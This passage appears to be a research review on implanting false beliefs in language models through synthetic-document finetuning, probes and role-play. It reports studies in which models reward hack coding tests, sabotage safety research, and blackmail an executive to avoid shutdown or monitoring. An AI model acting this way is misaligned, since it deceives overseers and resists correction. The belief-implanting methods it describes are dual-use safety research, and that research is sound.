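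Since a model may have learned to state an implanted fact without believing it, Slocum and colleagues also used probes. They trained an ordinary truth probe on true and false answers to 200 general-knowledge questions, then applied it to statements about the implanted facts. An edit passed only if the probe classed the false statement as true and the original fact as false. For the cake, the probe would have to class 450°F as true and 350°F as false.

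Facts implanted by SDF usually passed, except for the most egregious ones. Facts supplied in a prompt also usually passed, even though prompted models often dropped them when challenged. This probe can therefore classify a fact as true when the model is only going along with it.

In a second, more demanding test, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 others in the test that they had not implanted. They trained an "adversarial" probe on the correct labels for 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact. The probe could use any pattern in the model's activations that separated false facts from true ones. Including implanted true facts kept it from succeeding just by detecting which facts came from synthetic documents.

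The adversarial probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed every falsehood about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events, so this type of probe did not reliably distinguish those falsehoods from genuine knowledge.

The probe results don't show that the model disbelieved all the others. Activations carry a lot of information besides whether a statement is true, including its subject, its style and possibly where the model learned it. Similarly, a person might remember which of their beliefs came from a certain newspaper, and a brain scan that could identify those beliefs would not show that the person doubted them. To show disbelief, a probe would have to find a difference that the model itself uses to tell true from false.

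Several of the differences can be explained by the training data, without supposing that the model disbelieves the implanted facts. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text, and one adversarial probe seemed to exploit this. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow subject creates strong biases in a model's activations, which simple tools can use to identify the subject. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model without web text or the marker, they could find traces of the implanted fact while the model processed unrelated web pages.

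Asking the models directly gave similar results. Some could identify the implanted subject when told they had recently learned something false, but they did so about equally often when told they had learned something true. They were apparently detecting which subject was unusually prominent, not that the fact was false.

The same adversarial probe also relied on a pattern that normally appears when a model processes hypothetical scenarios. This result is harder to dismiss, because the model may have stored some implanted facts partly as suppositions. Even a trace that doesn't reflect disbelief could give a more capable model reason to doubt a fact, if that model learned what such traces usually mean.

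### Training one model to accept any fact

SDF requires new documents and a new round of training for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger's hybrid method avoids this by training a single model to accept whatever fact appears between special tags in its prompt. Their main experiments used Qwen3-8B. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never named the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning.

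The rate of belief on simple questions rose from 0.09 to 0.86 after 10,000 training facts. Most of the rise came from the first 100 facts, which brought the rate to 0.65, and the next two tenfold increases added roughly similar amounts. The test facts were not used in training but came from the same generator as the training facts, which may have raised the rate. On 50 false claims from two public test sets, the rate rose from about 0.16 after 100 training facts to about 0.6 after 4,000.

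The model did nearly as well on causal questions and Fermi estimates as models trained by ordinary SDF on a single fact, except when the fact was an event after its training data ended. Ordinary SDF implants such events most easily because nothing contradicts them. But this model had no information about them except the prompt, and it often cited the prompt as its source.

The model could invent a good deal to defend a tagged fact. A version based on OLMo-2-7B received the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When told that, according to Apple's own history, the company started in California in 1976, the model replied that a 2006 rebranding of the California headquarters had misled people. Dennett's patient similarly invented a name and a family for his brother in Cleveland.

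But it resisted pushback less than ordinary SDF models did. In one test on 80 facts, the user told the model twice that reliable sources contradicted its answer. After both objections, the trained model still asserted the false fact in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on a tagged fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt. This raised the figure to 55% and improved several other scores. However, the reward was almost the same as their main measure of belief, and they warn that the model may have learned only to stop mentioning the tag. In one failed version of the training, the model reached a belief rate of 1.0 by writing almost no reasoning, which left it little opportunity to mention where the fact had come from.

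Results from a larger model are another reason for caution. After similar training, Qwen3.6-27B acted on the tagged facts about 90% of the time, but it did so without naming the prompt in at most 20% of cases, so it mostly showed awareness that it was following the tag.

### Reading activations with the Jacobian lens

Because the behavioural scores had become hard to trust, Sutradhar and Roger also examined the model's activations with a tool called the Jacobian lens. It translates activations in the middle of the network into the words that they make the model more likely to produce. For an activation h at layer l, the lens first estimates its effect on the final layer by multiplying it by a matrix J, fitted separately for each layer. The model's own output step then converts the result into a score for every token:

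token scores = output(J_l h_l).

The researchers counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", in English and Chinese, among the ten highest-scoring tokens. If the model internally treated a fact as false, such words should appear among them even when its answer didn't contain them. The table gives the average count just after the model processed a tagged fact.

| Model | Fact in the prompt | Average count of falsity words |
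|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Ordinary SDF | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| Ordinary SDF | A false fact implanted in a different model | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | False | 0.013 |

The two rows for ordinary SDF are the most informative. These models still flagged other false facts, so SDF had changed how they responded to the implanted fact in particular rather than disabling whatever the lens detects.

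The low count for the model trained to accept tagged facts could instead be because the tags switch off its usual checking, whatever fact they contain. This model flagged false statements much less than the original model did even without the tags, and hardly flagged them at all inside the tags. Before reinforcement learning, the lens also failed to predict which facts the model would defend against push-back. If the lens measured belief in each fact, facts with fewer signs of falsity should have held up better. After reinforcement learning, this pattern did appear, to a moderate degree.

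It is also unclear whether the method would help with safety testing. Sutradhar and Roger placed the larger model in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Adding a tagged fact that the situation was real did not clearly change how often the model resorted to blackmail. It did so in 8 of 120 runs with the fact and 13 of 120 without it. But the model had rarely suspected a test even without the fact, so there was little suspicion to remove.

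### Blurring the real and the invented

An edit that teaches a model one false fact may also make it more willing to accept others. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional. Some were famous fictions, such as Hogwarts, and others were made up by the researchers, such as a mineral called orrenite and a river called the Ondari. The table shows the average probability each model gave to "real". The figures for ordinary SDF are averages over 25 models, each trained on a different fact.

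| Model | Real things | Famous fiction | Invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary SDF | 96.3% | 6.3% | 34.3% |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | 95.8% | 0.9% | 11.6% |

Ordinary SDF left the models' confidence in real things intact but made them far more likely to accept things that don't exist. The gap in confidence between real things and invented names fell from 0.938 to 0.620. A likely reason is that SDF documents describe people, studies and institutions nobody has heard of as fact, so the model learns not to doubt unfamiliar names. The model trained on tagged facts was less affected, probably because it could associate the inventions with the tags. It is unclear whether mixing in ordinary web text, as Slocum and colleagues did, would prevent the problem.

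This complicates the claim that SDF changes only one belief. A baker convinced of the new cake temperature would not also start believing in orrenite. Part of SDF's effect may be to make models more credulous in general, although the Jacobian lens results suggest this is not the whole effect, since the models still flagged most other falsehoods.

Wang and colleagues mention a longer-term risk. If models learn that people routinely plant false beliefs in them, they may stop trusting people who are telling them the truth.

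### Why documents work better than weight edits

Slocum and colleagues found some evidence that the difference between SDF and AlphaEdit is not simply due to SDF changing the weights more extensively. They normally trained a rank-64 addition to the weights, but a rank-one addition also implanted beliefs strongly if they repeated the training ten times. Hase and colleagues' rank-one edits, each trained on a single prompt, had almost never changed dependent answers. The two studies used very different models and tests, but together they suggest that the training text matters more than the form of the change.

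AlphaEdit also doesn't seem to fail for lack of repetition, since writing many differently worded edits for each claim did not consistently improve its results. It struggles with long stories partly because of their format. An edit that says only that "the amendment" passed does not specify which amendment. Adding the missing context makes the edit less precise, because the activations at the subject's last token also reflect the words before it, so AlphaEdit attaches the new fact partly to the wording of the sentence. The comparison therefore partly tests AlphaEdit on something it was not designed to do.

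The diversity of the documents has the clearest experimental support. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. Even when every document paraphrased the same description, the model did about as well on direct questions as it did with more variety. But variety greatly improved its performance on questions that required it to apply the fact elsewhere. A model can learn to repeat the cake temperature from paraphrases of one text, but it learns to connect the temperature with other subjects by also seeing it in recipes, equipment manuals and news stories.

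Diverse documents are also more likely to state the consequences that the tests cover. The description of the false world includes some of its implications, and a document about bakery equipment might explain that hotter ovens need more maintenance. The model could then answer the question about maintenance budgets from memory. Removing every mention of equipment from the documents and asking the question again would be a good test of this. If the model still allowed for hotter ovens, it would have worked out the consequence itself.

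A related concern, as with Gao and colleagues' training on questions, is that the model may rehearse the tested behaviour during training. SDF involves less rehearsal, because the documents are not conversations and the model does not practise writing oven code or defending itself in a debate. Hu, Wright and colleagues give preliminary evidence that a model's behaviour can change without such practice in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Documents that discussed reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in Claude models, but never demonstrated it, could make a model do it more or less often.

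The evidence is mixed on whether the documents persuade the model as a stack of consistent reports might persuade a person. Less plausible facts are harder to implant, as they would be if the model weighed new evidence against what it already knew. But the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made no clear difference. Slocum and colleagues also put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The models could recognise such a notice when asked about it. But the notice weakened the effect only for the egregious facts, whereas a careful reader would have rejected the others too.

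Telling the model to pretend had a much larger effect. The researchers began each training conversation by telling the model that the facts were false and that it should act as if they were true. When they later removed this instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers. The training had repeated the false facts as insistently as before, but the model had apparently learned them as part of an act.

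## A professed belief that did not shape later learning

What a model learns can depend on how the training presents the task, as Slocum and colleagues' instruction to pretend showed. Another possible test of an implanted belief, then, is to train the model on something new and see whether the belief changes what it learns. Jose and Stastny (2026) ran such a test in *Shallow Beliefs*. Their model professed the implanted belief and defended it when challenged, but its later training had the opposite of the expected effect.

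### Why a belief should change what training teaches

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow type of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations. MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in 2025 that reward hacking, or earning a task's reward without doing the task, can cause it. After learning to reward hack on coding tasks, their models also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

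In principle, reinforcement learning could teach a model to cheat only on these tasks, so it isn't obvious why the bad behaviour should spread. But a model could also become more likely to cheat by taking on a generally dishonest character. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that when researchers finetune models on harmful examples, this general solution is more stable and efficient than the narrow one. Jose and Stastny presume that models learn during pretraining to link reward hacking with misalignment, so rewarding one also brings out the other.

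A model that believed reward hacking was acceptable should be less affected. Suppose a company pays two employees for every loophole they use in its expense rules. One believes the company wants to find its loopholes, so the payments give her no reason to think she is dishonest. The other thinks he is cheating, and after a year he may start to cheat elsewhere.

A prompt can have this protective effect. In inoculation prompting, researchers state in the training prompt that reward hacking is acceptable in this case, then leave the statement out after training. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models trained this way still learned to reward hack but did not become broadly misaligned, and Jose and Stastny obtained the same result. But developers can use such a prompt only in training they control, and it can speed up the reward hacking. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether SDF could implant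 the same idea before this training began.

### What the model professed

Jose and Stastny generated about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, ten times as much text as Slocum and colleagues used for each false fact. The documents describe a fictional history in which AI developers come to value reward hacking because it exposes flaws in their tests. One is written as a magazine essay from 2035 about how developers changed their minds. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones.

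Before any reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny gave the model eleven tests of belief, most adapted from Slocum and colleagues. The document-trained model expressed the implanted belief more often than the original model in direct questions, in tasks that depended on it only indirectly, and in debates. They also showed it examples of reward hacking from the coding tasks they would later use for training. It judged these more favourably than the original model did, whether the answers were presented as its own or as another model's.

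They then used reinforcement learning to train both models on 103 coding problems where faulty tests allowed reward hacking to succeed. As a control, they trained some models on a version without the loopholes. Because reinforcement learning results can vary between runs, they did five runs for each condition without documents and four for each condition with them.

The misalignment score averages ten measures. Eight come from conversations in which another AI model tries to draw out bad behaviour, such as deceiving a user. The other two come from fictional workplace scenarios. In one, the model can use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system that would monitor the model. In the other, it can frame a colleague for breaking the law.

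### What the model learned

The document-trained model ended up more misaligned than the original model after the same training. Its four runs scored from 0.37 to 0.55, while the original model's five runs scored from 0.25 to 0.36. If the implanted belief had worked like the prompt, the document-trained model would have learned to reward hack without becoming more misaligned.

There are 126 ways to divide nine scores into a group of four and a group of five. If the documents had made no difference, each division would have been equally likely, and only one puts the four highest scores in the group of four. The probability of this result by chance is 1/126, or p = 0.008, the lowest value possible with so few runs.

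Part of the gap existed before the reinforcement learning. The documents alone had raised the model's score on the blackmail scenario from about 0 to about 0.9. Jose and Stastny are not sure why, and they note that critics have called this type of scenario unrealistic. The table leaves out the blackmail scenario.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to reward hack | After training without loopholes |
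|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.265 | 0.298 | – |
| Trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.334 |

On this measure, learning to reward hack raised the original model's score by only 0.033, so there was little misalignment for the documents to prevent. The document-trained model's score rose by 0.134, about four times as much. Most of that increase depended on reward hacking, because training without loopholes raised the score by only 0.036.

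The document-trained model also learned to reward hack sooner, but the extra practice probably had little effect. Both models were reward hacking almost every time by the end, and Jose and Stastny point out that their training method compares several answers to the same problem, so a model learns almost nothing once all of them earn the reward. The document-trained model's misalignment stopped rising at that point.

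Inoculation prompting still reduced misalignment in the document-trained model, although one of the two prompts worked unreliably. If the model had already applied the belief while learning, a prompt with the same message should have made little difference.

### Adding an association and overriding one

SDF might have been unable to affect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. To check this, Jose and Stastny generated another 19,000 documents, in which AI systems that reward hack are also consequentialists, meaning that they judge actions by their outcomes. Llama doesn't normally connect the two. Learning to reward hack hardly changed how often the original model gave consequentialist answers to moral questions, and SDF alone didn't raise the rate much either. But when the model trained on these documents learned to reward hack, it became much more consequentialist.

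Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can add an association that steers later learning, but at this scale it can't override one the model already has. Pretraining uses hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens, so a few hundred million tokens of SDF may change what a model professes without removing what it learned earlier.

Jose and Stastny acknowledge that this distinction is a simplification. The first set of documents also added something, a link between reward hacking and being helpful. The two experiments also had different aims, since one was meant to make a trait appear and the other to keep one from appearing. Repeatedly mentioning two ideas together could explain both results. The second set of documents often mentions reward hacking together with consequentialism, and the first often mentions it together with misalignment, if only to deny the connection. For example, the essay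 from 2035 describes the old view that reward hacking was a warning sign, then rejects it. Jose and Stastny suspect that the first set strengthened the link it was supposed to weaken.

A related experiment gives some support to both explanations. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token with no previous meaning to a 120-billion-parameter model. They trained the model on documents in which AI systems behave badly when this token is in the prompt and normally otherwise. They then finetuned it to give dangerous advice, with the token in the prompt. When they removed the token, the model gave misaligned answers to 17% of questions on other subjects, compared with 41% for a similar model trained without the documents. This result fits Jose and Stastny's distinction, because the token had no earlier associations to override.

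But more documents did not always help. In a further experiment, the rate rose from 19% with 300 million tokens of documents to 26% with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the examples of bad behaviour may have become more prominent than the condition attached to them. They cite evidence that models struggle to learn negations and conditions from documents. If so, a large set of documents denying that reward hacking is a sign of misalignment could lead a model to associate the two. Comparing these documents with others that praise reward hacking without mentioning misalignment would help show whether this happened.

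### Did the test measure the right belief?

Slocum and colleagues implanted factual claims, such as a baking temperature, whereas "reward hacking is acceptable" is a value judgment. Many of Jose and Stastny's questions, including those used in the debates and other challenges, could be answered from the fictional history alone. For example, one asks whether a standards body has published rules for this kind of testing, and another asks whether large AI companies have launched programmes for it. A person can believe that a whole industry approves of something and still think it is wrong.

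Other questions did ask for the model's own judgment, but one of them describes an AI system that finds a loophole and reports it to its developers. The essay from 2035 also praises systems that reveal the flaws they find. But the reinforcement learning rewarded the model for passing the tests, whether or not it reported anything. Someone who fully accepted the documents could approve of reporting a loophole and condemn silently exploiting one. So the implanted belief might not have justified what the model was learning to do.

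The model viewed the actual examples of reward hacking favourably, which counts against this objection, though that view may reflect a more positive attitude to reward hacking in general. Jose and Stastny accept that documents about the specific behaviour in their tasks might have worked better.

It is also unclear whether inoculation prompting works by changing what the model believes. The model may learn to behave badly only when the prompt is present, and behave well once researchers remove it. O'Brien and colleagues cite evidence that bad behaviour can return when a later prompt resembles the one used in training. If inoculation works this way, an implanted belief couldn't protect a model by the same means, because researchers can't remove it after training. Its failure to protect the model would then be weak evidence of how deep the belief was. But the meaning of the prompt seems to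 matter, because the same prompts did not reduce misalignment when O'Brien and colleagues used them with a model that had no documents to give the new term a meaning.

The documents may also have damaged the model more generally. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, applied SDF to the same finished Llama chat model as Jose and Stastny did. A score for how decisively the model preferred one thing to another fell from 84.8 to 41.6. When they instead trained the model's pretrained version on the documents and transferred the weight changes to the chat model, the score fell only to 73.3. A damaged model might be easier to push into bad behaviour, but general damage doesn't readily explain why the document-trained model's misalignment rose so much more when it learned to reward hack than when it trained without loopholes.

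### Whether document training survives later training

Other studies from 2026 help show when the effects of training on documents last. According to Jose and Stastny, Li and colleagues trained models on documents that linked unrelated traits, such as a taste for certain cheeses and pro-American values. Later training a model to show one trait also brought out the other. This is another case of a new association shaping later learning.

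Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found a similar effect and then tried to undo it. They invented a world in which an AI system assigns crews to trading voyages, and trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter for assigning crews fairly. They then finetuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%.

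The charter was fictional, so the model had no earlier beliefs about it to override. The result therefore suggests that a new association can shape later learning when the later training leaves the matter open, but may be overridden when that training contradicts it. Jose and Stastny's experiment with consequentialism fits this, since the coding tasks neither rewarded nor penalised moral opinions. An existing preference for profit may still have made the 164 examples more effective. When Baines and colleagues started with documents that favoured profit and used the same number of examples against it, the rate of profitable choices fell less, from 92% to 46%.

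Later training can also weaken the effects of documents without contradicting them. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used documents to make a small Llama model more compassionate towards animals. The advantage disappeared after they finetuned it on about 5,000 unrelated instruction-following examples.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, by Korbak and colleagues, describes a test on a larger reasoning model. The researchers used about 230,000 documents from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which had found that such documents have weaker but still noticeable effects after further training. One version of the documents showed AI systems behaving well, and the other showed them behaving badly. After training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, the models trained on the two versions still differed on questions similar to the documents.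 They scored about the same on most tests of realistic conversation, and their average scores on tasks that required action did not differ significantly. The model trained on examples of bad behaviour did better on one test of concern for human welfare.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report more lasting effects. They trained Claude models on documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AI systems. In their largest version, this reduced the rate of blackmail in a fictional scenario from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack where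 its training encourages it.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught a model the rules in its constitution through documents, example answers and reinforcement learning, then rewarded it for breaking some of them. The model learned to break them, although some effects of the earlier training remained. When it gave harmful answers, it was more likely than a model without the constitution to argue that its rules did not apply.

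### Belief and habit

People also hold beliefs that don't control their habits. Someone raised to think card games are sinful may later become convinced that they are harmless, yet still feel guilty when playing. We would usually say that this person believes card games are harmless but still associates them with sin. A belief can be sincere and fairly well connected to other beliefs without controlling everything the person feels or learns.

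After the 164 contrary examples, Baines and colleagues' model still knew the charter and said about as often as before that it preferred following rules to making a profit, but it now usually chose profit. Its statements and its choices seem to have had partly separate causes. A dispositionalist could say that the model half believed in the charter, because it was disposed to talk like a believer but not to assign crews like one.

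The same could be true of Jose and Stastny's model. Its answers followed from the new belief and stayed consistent with it under challenge, but the old link between reward hacking and misalignment may still have shaped what it learned. That would be a good reason to call the belief shallow, and it would explain why the documents did not protect the model, but not why they made it more misaligned. If the belief had no influence on later learning, the document-trained model should have ended up about as misaligned as the original one. Its misalignment increased more, which suggests that the documents affected what the model learned through associations that the tests of belief had not detected.

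## Whether the edited belief is the model's, a character's or nobody's

A language model can also state beliefs that belong to someone else. When asked to play Charles Darwin in 1882, it argues for natural selection and denies knowing about DNA, though it could explain DNA outside the role. If one model can express the beliefs of many characters, an edit might change what the model believes, what one of its characters believes, or only text that nobody believes.

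People who play roles keep their own beliefs separate from their characters'. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen, who often says that things were better before bards came to court. Roberta needn't agree, but she has beliefs about the Queen, such as how the Queen reacts when a bard speaks out of turn. If the other player convinced her that the Queen had come to like bards, Roberta would play the Queen differently without changing her own opinion of bards. An edit could likewise change how a model plays a character without changing what the model itself believes.

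### Asking a model to be Darwin

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether playing a role changes what a model treats as true. They used ten historical figures and five typical people from past eras. For each character, they collected 120 false claims the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the role from a general willingness to accept falsehoods.

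They put models into these roles in four ways:

- A system prompt described the character, the era and the limits of the character's knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers in the prompt gave biographical facts without naming the character.
- Finetuning trained the model on 300 answers in the character's voice.
- Open Character Training taught the model to answer according to a short constitution for the character, then trained it on the character's descriptions of himself or herself.

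For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment, mainly from training on bad medical advice. Nobody had asked these models to play a part.

The researchers used a truth probe, scaled so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They also adapted two tests from Slocum and colleagues. In one, they made it appear that the model had just asserted the false claim, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," and counted how often the model stood by it. In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

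The models took on the roles easily. With a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B stayed in character on every question about its name, birthplace and era, and after finetuning it did so 98.4% of the time. The table shows how deeply three types of training affected the same model.

| Training | Rise in the probe's truth score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
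| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is only roughly comparable with the others because it covers different claims. Its truth score covers only falsehoods about historical atrocities and the people responsible for them, while its other two figures also cover many other subjects.

Finetuning made the model sound like the character but hardly changed how it represented the character's mistakes. When challenged, it often withdrew a false claim while still speaking as the character. It stood by true statements from the character's era 64.9% of the time, so it wasn't agreeing with every objection. The real Darwin would have had little reason to give up the aether so quickly, because the experts of his day accepted it. The model's modern knowledge seems to have affected how it played the character.

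Open Character Training had a deeper effect. After it, the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. But the truth score rose only modestly relative to the claims the character would have rejected, by 0.12 at one layer and 0.20 at another. The smaller Qwen 3 8B stood by the character's false claims less often, in 41.6% of cases.

The Llama model with emergent misalignment stood by its false claims 56% of the time but by ordinary truths only 35% of the time, so the models with emergent misalignment were not just stubborn. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's own view of the world. If they are right, training can change whether a model treats a fact as true without ever mentioning that fact, and may fail to do so even when it makes the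 model assert the fact hundreds of times.

### What a truth probe measures during a role

The small rise in truth scores doesn't show that the model had no representation of Darwin's opinions. The researchers trained the probe on plain statements outside any role, so it may measure only what the model treats as true in general. That might change little when the model plays Darwin, just as a good actor's own beliefs wouldn't change during a performance.

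Other research suggests that models do represent what characters think. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2024) found structured representations of the beliefs of self and others in 12 models, though changes to the prompt easily disrupted them. *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* examined how models distinguish a character's belief from reality, such as when a character thinks a red box is blue. In three models, the two colours seemed to share one internal format, and a separate mechanism selected the one the question asked for. Replacing the activity for one colour with the activity for the other moved the answer 87% to 95% of the way to the other colour. If models handle edited facts similarly, an edit could store the right value and still fail because the model retrieves it only when asked what some character thinks.

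Truth probes can also give very different results as a conversation goes on. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) chose a direction in the activations of Gemma 3 27B that separated factual answers from false ones, even when the user declared "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot talks about the power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. On questions related to the conversation, the representations reversed, so false answers looked factual and factual ones looked false. Representations of basic science stayed roughly the same. A science-fiction story presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

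It is unclear why these conversations changed so much when the historical roles changed so little. Lampinen and colleagues measured activations as the model processed its own "yes" or "no", whereas the role-playing study mostly measured them at the end of the user's statement. This is probably not the whole explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they placed the statements in the model's own turn. A long conversation may draw a model further into a role than a description does. Running both procedures on the same claims would help explain the difference.

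If a conversation can reverse a truth probe's reading, then the fact that a probe classifies an implanted claim as true isn't enough to show whose belief it is.

### Beliefs of simulated authors

One answer is that only the characters have beliefs. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model learns to imitate many authors who disagree with each other. To predict how a text continues, the model has to infer what its author probably thinks.

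Andreas illustrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements, A, and others believe a different set, B. A third group believes both sets, even though they contradict each other. Each article has one author and contains ten statements. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles, without labels showing who wrote them.

The network learned to distinguish the types of author. Of the new articles it wrote, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and the remaining 36% only with someone who believed both sets. A simple classifier could identify the author type from the network's activations halfway through an article with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average internal state for A articles, it produced A statements 89% of the time.

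This network has no coherent view of its small world, but it can write like someone who has one. Andreas thinks the same is true of language models trained on text by people with incompatible beliefs. He writes that beliefs in these models "exist only for individual agents being modeled in context". For example, a model continuing "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that" has to predict what else someone who believes this would think.

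On this view, an edit that fails to spread has changed only some of the simulated authors. Hase and colleagues point out that an edit comes with too little context to make clear whose belief it is supposed to change. The failures should then depend on what kind of writer the model is imitating. An edited model might place the Eiffel Tower in Rome throughout an encyclopedia entry but in Paris throughout a tourist's diary. SDF's success with varied documents fits this account, since those documents imitate many types of writer.

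A change of author is a less convincing explanation of the reversal failures. An author who thought Paris was the capital of England would say so whichever way someone asked the question. When a model gives the new answer in one direction and the old one in the other, with no change of voice, the editing method is a more likely cause.

### A store of text

Another answer is that nobody has the belief. The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards language models as a "cultural technology", like a library or a printing press. Some AI researchers similarly treat them as databases that answer questions in ordinary language.

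A library doesn't aim to keep its books consistent. If a new guidebook places the Eiffel Tower in Rome while an old atlas places it in Paris, the fault lies with whoever forgot to replace the atlas, not with the library's reasoning. Hase and colleagues similarly conclude that if models are databases, any contradictions in them are the fault of the people who built them.

On the database view, each consequence of an edited fact should therefore stay as it was until someone edits it too. This fits the failures on reversed and multi-hop questions well. It fits less well when a model uses the edited fact in an unfamiliar task, such as writing code for an oven, unless its training documents had already covered something similar.

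*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) partly defends the comparison of models to libraries, arguing that even a model's entirely new sentences could get their meaning from the texts it learned from, as a photocopy gets its meaning from the original. The library view has more trouble with a model that makes up a new name and uses it to refer to something. It can explain this only by becoming much more complicated, and it then predicts the model's behaviour less well than the assumption that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions. This is an argument that the model really has beliefs only if one has some sympathy for interpretationism.

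Chat training is another problem for the database view because it rewards true and consistent answers, which gives a model a goal beyond storing whatever its developers put in. But Hase and colleagues note that nobody knows how far this training has changed what models do.

### Beliefs of the model's own

Hofweber and colleagues think this reward for truth is enough for a model to have beliefs of its own. If they are right, an edit that fails to spread is a real failure, because the model should have revised its other beliefs too. Either the method didn't produce a proper change of belief, or the model couldn't keep its beliefs consistent. If training for truth matters as much as they think, edits should spread further in a model with such training than in its pretrained version.

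*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* found that larger pretrained-only models were more coherent than smaller ones. Coherence alone may therefore not distinguish a model that aims at truth from one that has become good at predicting what coherent authors write.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more cautious about whether models have beliefs. They find strong evidence that models represent the world. In one experiment, researchers trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The researchers could then use probes to read the state of each square from the network's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. But Goldstein and Levinstein think beliefs also require stable dispositions to act, and they leave open whether models have them. AI agents can now plan and carry out long programming tasks, which suggests that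 they do. But the agents' goals come from users, and many agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones.

The most serious problem, in their view, is that a small change to a prompt can make a model behave very differently. They suggest two possible replies. The first is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs, so an edit would change what every future agent starts with rather than the mind of one lasting believer. The second is that the model has stable beliefs but often says something else, for example to please the user. If so, its answers after an edit may not show whether it holds the edited belief.

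Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss an argument by the philosopher Grace Helton. She argues that believers ought to revise a belief when they get strong evidence against it, and that nobody can be obliged to do something impossible. She concludes that a state that cannot respond to evidence is not a belief. A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so what the weights store seems to fail this test. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still change its mind within a conversation, because its activations respond to what it reads. Helton's argument would then allow beliefs in the activations but not in the weights. An edit to the weights would change which beliefs the model tends to form when it reads a prompt, but would not itself write a belief.

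### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Three studies from 2026 tested whether unedited models have anything like beliefs. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria, using probes on each model's running representation and on single attention heads. In large models, the probes separated true statements from false ones well (accuracy), and pushing activations along a probe's direction reliably changed the model's behaviour (use). Probes trained on varied data found a direction that worked across subjects (uniformity). These results are more encouraging than those of *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025), where two earlier types of probe failed to generalise in basic ways.

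When an edited fact fails to spread to related facts, the model is less coherent. But unedited models were only moderately coherent to begin with, so even a perfect editing method might leave some contradictions. The results on use are good evidence against a purely passive store of text, but they don't rule out simulated authors, because representing truth and relying on it would also help a model imitate mostly truthful writers.

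### Predicting decisions from a single belief

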